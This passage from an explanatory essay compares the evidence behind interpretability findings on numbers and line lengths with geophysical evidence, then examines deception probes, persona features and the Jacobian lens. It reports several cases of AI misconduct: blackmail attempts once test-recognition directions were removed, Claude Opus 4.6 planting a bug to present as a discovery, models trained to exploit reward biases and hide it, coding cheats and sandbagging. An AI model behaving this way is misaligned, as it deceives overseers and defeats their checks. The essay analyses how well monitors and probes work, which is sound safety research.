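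Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, inserted activations for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer for three kinds of replacement: the actual activations, the fitted helix, and a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. It also gives a rise for a replacement that keeps only the nine directions in which the activations vary most, a standard simplification.

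| Task | Actual activations | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solving *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86 per cent of the effect of the real activations, and the polynomial only 37 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The original helix therefore did not succeed just because it had many adjustable terms. It worked less well for division and multiplication, so the models probably represent something else about numbers too.

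Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They suspect that the neurons add the numbers using the same identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this calculation.

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 for a rival view, that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each carried by particular neurons. Formulas based on the helix reproduced about 75 per cent of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons, which supports the helix but doesn't exclude additional rules. The evidence for the helix was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Finding the same periods in all three models is less impressive than finding the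 same stripes in several oceans, because the models all learned from text that uses decimal numbers.

### Counting the characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task that language models learn without being deliberately taught. Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model has to predict where each line ends. It receives text as tokens, without being told how many characters each contains. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line so far has 42. The model should predict a line break if the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, but not if it is "tin", which does.

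Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and compared the model's activations with the true character counts. A linear probe predicted the count from the activations, explaining 98.5 per cent of its variance. The counts lie along a twisting curve in the activations, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in the average activations across counts. The probe's result alone could have wrongly suggested that the counts lie along a straight line.

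The model represents the width of the previous line on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a width a few characters larger, so these heads respond just before the line is full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together. After finding the first of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

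Removing the six dimensions that represent the character count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activations in the aluminium example with those for a different count, the prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

They also used their explanation to predict an error. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in some computer code they attend to "@@" instead. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, the heads shifted part of their attention to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tested had only a moderate effect, but pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is stronger evidence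 than a good fit, because nobody would have expected "@@" to matter without knowing how the heads worked.

Some steps remain unexplained, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. The curve may also not be simple over a wider range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealized helix explained only 18 per cent of the variance in a base model's activations for counts from 20 to 300. Removing that helix did little harm at the line widths originally studied and more on longer lines. This does not contradict Gurnee and colleagues, whose curve is more complicated than a helix, but it is a reason not to treat a neat shape as the whole mechanism.

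### Many circuits for one behaviour

As with magnetic profiles, several explanations can fit a network's outputs equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted these explanations in networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this function from simpler logical steps, so the question is which steps the network uses.

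Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign a logical step to every neuron that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 on average, which made more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might carry out each one. They accepted a match only if interventions on the network and on the algorithm always had the same effect. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

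Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had only one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one by the second.

Rival explanations are easy to find in these networks because two binary inputs have only four combinations. Many of the 85 circuits may also overlap. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

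They also discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit. An explanation that correctly predicts how a network will respond to changes may be useful even if another does equally well. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to control behaviour that has already been tested, but it is less reassuring if two explanations agree on every tested input and might disagree on a new one.

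Circuits in language models have a related problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) checked whether a task's circuits use the same components across examples, and whether other tasks use different ones. Circuits made of whole layers and attention heads were consistent, and removing their shared components did more damage than removing a random set of the same size. But circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same layers of neurons, so they revealed little about any one task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example.

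### Interpretability scores on untrained networks

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. There may be millions of features, so researchers use a language model to describe each one from examples of text that activate it. They then score each description by how well it predicts which new text will activate the feature.

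In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on transformers with random weights and found that the automated scores did not distinguish them from trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text it receives, so a feature that responds to a particular word can be easy to describe even if it reflects only the input.

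This undermines the scores more than the features. If a high score is about as likely for an untrained network as for a trained one, it is almost no evidence of what the network has learned. Interventions that test behaviour are much less vulnerable, because an untrained network can't add or predict line breaks and so has no ability for an ablation to remove.

### Is there an equivalent of the dated lavas?

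The table sets the three cases beside the stripes:

| Case | Independent check | What researchers fit | Where else it appears | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-floor stripes | dates of reversals from lavas | one spreading rate for each ridge | several oceans | impossible |
| Modular addition | correct sums | several frequencies and their strengths | other runs of the same design, but not all designs | removing the frequencies destroys the ability |
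| Number helix | correct sums | a line and four circles at each layer | three language models | the fitted helix has most of the effect of the real activations |
| Character count | true counts | a curve in six dimensions | studied in detail in one model | changing the count changes the line break |

The evidence from the small network comes closest to that from the stripes, and in one respect it is better, because Nanda and colleagues could remove the supposed cause and see the effect disappear. But the independent check is weaker in all three networks. The lavas gave geophysicists the sequence of polarities recorded in the rock itself. Correct sums and character counts show only what a network should output or track, and several internal methods may achieve that. To match the stripes more closely, researchers would need an independent record of the method the network uses, which training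 does not provide.

Gurnee and colleagues also chose favourable cases, and they recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This is sensible, but it means that a few successes are little evidence of how often such an analysis would work. Their first attempt, using only probes and patching, failed because they did not yet know which quantities to look for. Even with the right features, they relied on being able to calculate the true count for any text, and they expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that are hard to express as a number.

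## Can an AI system's aims or deceptions be read as clearly?

Aims and deceptions are hard to express as numbers. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story, and the words often don't show which. Developers want to tell these apart because a model that deliberately deceives people might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of deception and hidden aims in models' activations.

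### How a deception probe works

The most common tool is the linear probe. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential one in February 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train it. Researchers first give the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They then supply the model's answer themselves, for example a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the". The answer is the same under both prompts, so any difference in the activations comes from the prompt. They ignore the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from the end of the sentence whether it is true.

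The average activations over the remaining tokens form a list of numbers, **h**. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results (written **w**·**h**) and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(**w**·**h** + *b*)))

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 under the deceptive prompt and close to 0 under the honest one. Researchers can then score answers that the model itself writes in other situations.

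Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Why most alarms can be false

To use a probe as a monitor, developers choose a threshold and investigate every answer that scores above it. Suppose the probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, 1,000 are deceptive and the probe catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest answers. The share of alarms that are true is

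950/(950 + 9,990) = 0.087

or about 9 per cent.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common deception is. The example is also optimistic. If the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.998 to catch 95 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch about 56 per cent, and only about 5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

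A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of deception by 0.95/0.01, or 95, so one alarm raises them from 1:999 to about 1:10.5, and a second raises them to about 9:1. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and about 15 per cent of double alarms are true. Two probes trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, just as neighbouring stripe boundaries may match or fail together.

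### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts, but it still achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on more realistic tests. In one, the model played a trading bot that could trade on inside information and then lie about it to its manager. Another involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and tested it on ten sets of answers. They also tried other pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, many aimed at a particular kind of deception. The table gives the AUROC for five of the sets. Three are from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state.

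| Test set | Original prompts | Best prompts for that set |
|---|---|---|
| Lies on instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The figures in the right-hand column are inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best prompts for each set after seeing the results. When they chose one pair of prompts in advance for all ten sets, the average rose only to 0.721.

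An AUROC of 0.374 means honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones. Geophysicists could calculate where a magnetic profile would be upside down, as over the Carlsberg Ridge, but nobody has a comparable formula for predicting whether a probe will score a new kind of deception higher or lower than honesty.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations. If it does, a probe trained on one kind of deception should score at least 0.90 on the others. Kumar made this prediction before collecting any data, and it failed in all four Gemma 3 models tested (1 to 27 billion weights). In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 1.00 on new examples of the same kind. Its AUROC fell to 0.46 on deceptive role play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted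 the model's apparent beliefs.

Kumar also found that 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive factual answers were correct, even though the models had been told to lie. The probe for the largest model scored 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on these correct answers, so it was detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself.

Some failures came from narrow training data and could be fixed. When the largest model was asked to answer in an unusual style, such as a pirate's, a probe could do no better than chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. This is encouraging for developers who know what variations to expect, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on instructed lies would detect a model that deceived for reasons of its own.

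### A feature for a toxic character

A probe can find only what its training examples represent. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started instead from a change in behaviour and looked for features that might explain it. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned the company's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each set contained 6,000 bad answers on one subject, such as insecure code or wrong advice about health or car repair. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

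To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that seemed most promising. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. Of the ten features with the strongest effects on malicious behaviour, the strongest was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malicious behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

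The increase in this feature separated every malicious model from every well-behaved one in the comparison. This separation is weaker evidence because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features partly by how much they increased in nine of the same malicious models. The steering is better evidence because it shows that the feature can cause the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The models gave malicious answers only when at least 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The toxic feature rose substantially when only 5 per cent was bad, while the behavioural score was still zero. They suggest using such features as an early warning. But the models that misbehaved were different ones, trained on more bad data. A model trained on 5 per cent bad data might never have behaved maliciously, so the warning could have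 been a false alarm.

Later work supports the main finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. As with the number helix, the agreement between models may partly reflect similar training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares persona directions with random ones, and extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so they cannot have been chosen because they happen to fit one.

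Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew the bad behaviour, could produce it at will and could compare the model with an earlier version. An auditor looking for an unknown aim might have none of these advantages.

### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations there would change the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 passages of text:

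*J* = average of ∂**h**(final)/∂**h**(layer)

Multiplying a model's current activations by *J* and converting the result into a score for every token gives a ranked list of words. On average, the activations would make the model more likely to produce these words, either immediately or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by comparing it to the thoughts that people can describe and control.

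The researchers could check the lens on simple tasks. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the list before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the answer changed to rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

They then used the lens on a test in which the model manages a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as a test.

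To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, they removed the directions for about 30 such words and ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Model intact | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that calls the situation a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling on that side would be below 1 in 8,000. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, because the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds.

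The lens also gave suggestive readings in other audits of Anthropic's models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, describes a case in which an auditor gave the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported other invented news. While it processed the results, the lens's list contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In a coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, inserted one itself and prepared to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens's readings at the turning point, and "fake" appeared there before the model's own text mentioned deception.

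These readings are vivid, but the researchers already knew what the model had done when they interpreted them. Some lists make no sense to them, and the method misses concepts that have no single-token name. It also captures at most about 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The researchers warn that well-practised behaviour might bypass this part of the model, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

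### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can test detection methods more strictly on a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw or aim. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues described one with a hidden objective. They taught it that reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

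Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it. The fourth did not, and it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Most studies of deception lack a blind test like this, with a known answer. But the successful teams could use the training data and the model's behaviour as well as its activations, so the result doesn't show that activations alone would have been enough to find the objective.

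The Jacobian lens gave a more direct reading of the same model. When the researchers asked the model an ordinary question such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the answer. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective.

This might show an aim, or only that the model had learned a lot about biased reward models. A second model organism strengthens this doubt. Its developers first trained it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it for solving such tasks, which led it to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were already common in the lens after the first stage, before the model had learned to cheat for reward. The signal grew stronger after the second stage, so it may partly reflect an aim. To separate the two, researchers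 would need a comparison model that had learned the same facts without the aim of exploiting them.

### The shortage of known examples

The biggest difficulty may be finding examples on which to test a detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have no set of answers they can confidently label as strategic deception. Strategic deception here means a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Bilal Chughtai also helped develop the probe of February 2025.

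Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting on reflex, like the opossum. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the other party seems to know and see whether the model adjusts its behaviour to match.

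Role play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked who would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a liar's dialogue is not lying, so a good lie detector might be right not to flag this response.

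A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. A researcher who labelled its answers as lies might be mistaken. Observers can generally infer a person's beliefs from their actions if they know what the person wants. With a language model, they are often unsure both what it believes and what it wants.

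Model organisms don't remove these doubts. Developers know what they trained a model to do, but they have to use the same uncertain methods to work out whether the training produced a reflex, a role or a real aim. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer, because that reasoning may include an explicit plan to deceive. But a detector tested only on these cases might miss deception that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

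A detector can still be useful before anyone settles what a model believes or wants. Developers can choose specific acts to detect, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes it. Smith and colleagues agree that this may be easier. In the Opus 4.6 session, for example, the log shows that the model inserted the invented bug. If the model had then reported the bug as a genuine find, the report would have contradicted what the model did, whatever its motive.

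The stripes also support this reply. In 1966 geophysicists compared the detailed pattern their hypothesis predicted with an independent record, without having a set of ridges labelled as spreading or not spreading. Researchers might likewise manage without labelled examples if they had a theory of deception that made equally detailed predictions about activations. They don't have one yet, so the argument of Smith and colleagues remains strong for strategic deception, though it is weaker for specific acts.

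### What could take the place of the dated lavas?

Several records could provide an independent check on a reading, but each covers only part of the question:

| Possible check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | whether a statement is false | whether the model was mistaken |
| Written reasoning | an openly stated plan to deceive | plans that the model doesn't write down |
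| A log of the model's actions | whether its report contradicts what it did | why it did so |
| The training record of a model organism | what the developers tried to instil | what aim, if any, resulted |
| Later behaviour | whether a predicted act took place | aims that never get an opportunity |

The lavas and the sea floor recorded the same reversals. A training record is less direct evidence, because it describes a cause of the aim, not the aim itself. Model organisms can therefore show that a method fails or that it detects a particular kind of training. They can serve as an independent check, as the lavas did, only if other tests confirm that the training produced the intended aim. For aims that nobody instilled, later behaviour is the most promising check, since researchers can't tailor a reading to events that haven't happened yet.

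A deception probe usually reduces a whole answer to one score, which many things can raise. A long, irregular sequence is much harder to match by chance. The Jacobian lens produces words at every token, so it could in principle provide a long sequence. In the blackmail test, words about leverage appeared with the emails about the affair, and words about survival appeared later, with the news of the shutdown. But this order largely follows the order of the emails, and nobody had predicted it.

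Training can also change the internal signals that researchers read, whereas studying the stripes could not alter them.

In other respects, AI researchers keep the advantages they had when studying arithmetic. They have full access to the activations and can intervene in the system. They can also repeat an experiment hundreds of times from the same starting point, which geophysicists could not do with the Earth.

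### A test that could settle the matter

These advantages let researchers create an irregular sequence like the one in the lavas. One team could train models from several developers to have a hidden aim, such as favouring a certain supplier whenever nobody will check an order. The team would first confirm the aim with varied behavioural tests. It would also train a twin of each model that learned the same facts and detected the same lack of checks, but treated all suppliers equally.

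Each model would then handle 40 orders, and the checks would switch on or off eight times, at random points between orders. There are about 61.5 million ways to choose these points. A second team would publish its method and its standard for success beforehand. It would receive only the activations from before each choice, and would have to identify which models had the aim and when it was active.

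The twins are essential because a method that detected only the lack of checks would recover the same sequence from both models in a pair, much as Kumar's probe gave the same score to lies and to correct answers. To pass, the second team would have to report the sequence for the models with the aim and no sequence for their twins. It would also have to identify the directions responsible. Removing those directions should stop the favouritism without harming the rest of the work, and removing the same number of random directions should leave the favouritism in place.

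The false-alarm rate needs its own test. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the method catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers, the false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 10,000 for 90 per cent of alarms to be true. Testing about 30,000 independent honest answers with no false alarms would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than this. The answers would have to include fiction, role play and discussions of deception, which are the most likely to set off a probe falsely.

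Success would show that the method can read aims that developers instilled. To show that it can also read aims that arise unintentionally, the second team would have to examine new models and deposit its predictions before anyone tested their behaviour. If it named five models out of 20 that would falsify a report when given the chance, and exactly those five did, the probability of picking them by luck would be 1 in 15,504. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of a team that had only talked to the models, because otherwise the activations would have added nothing.
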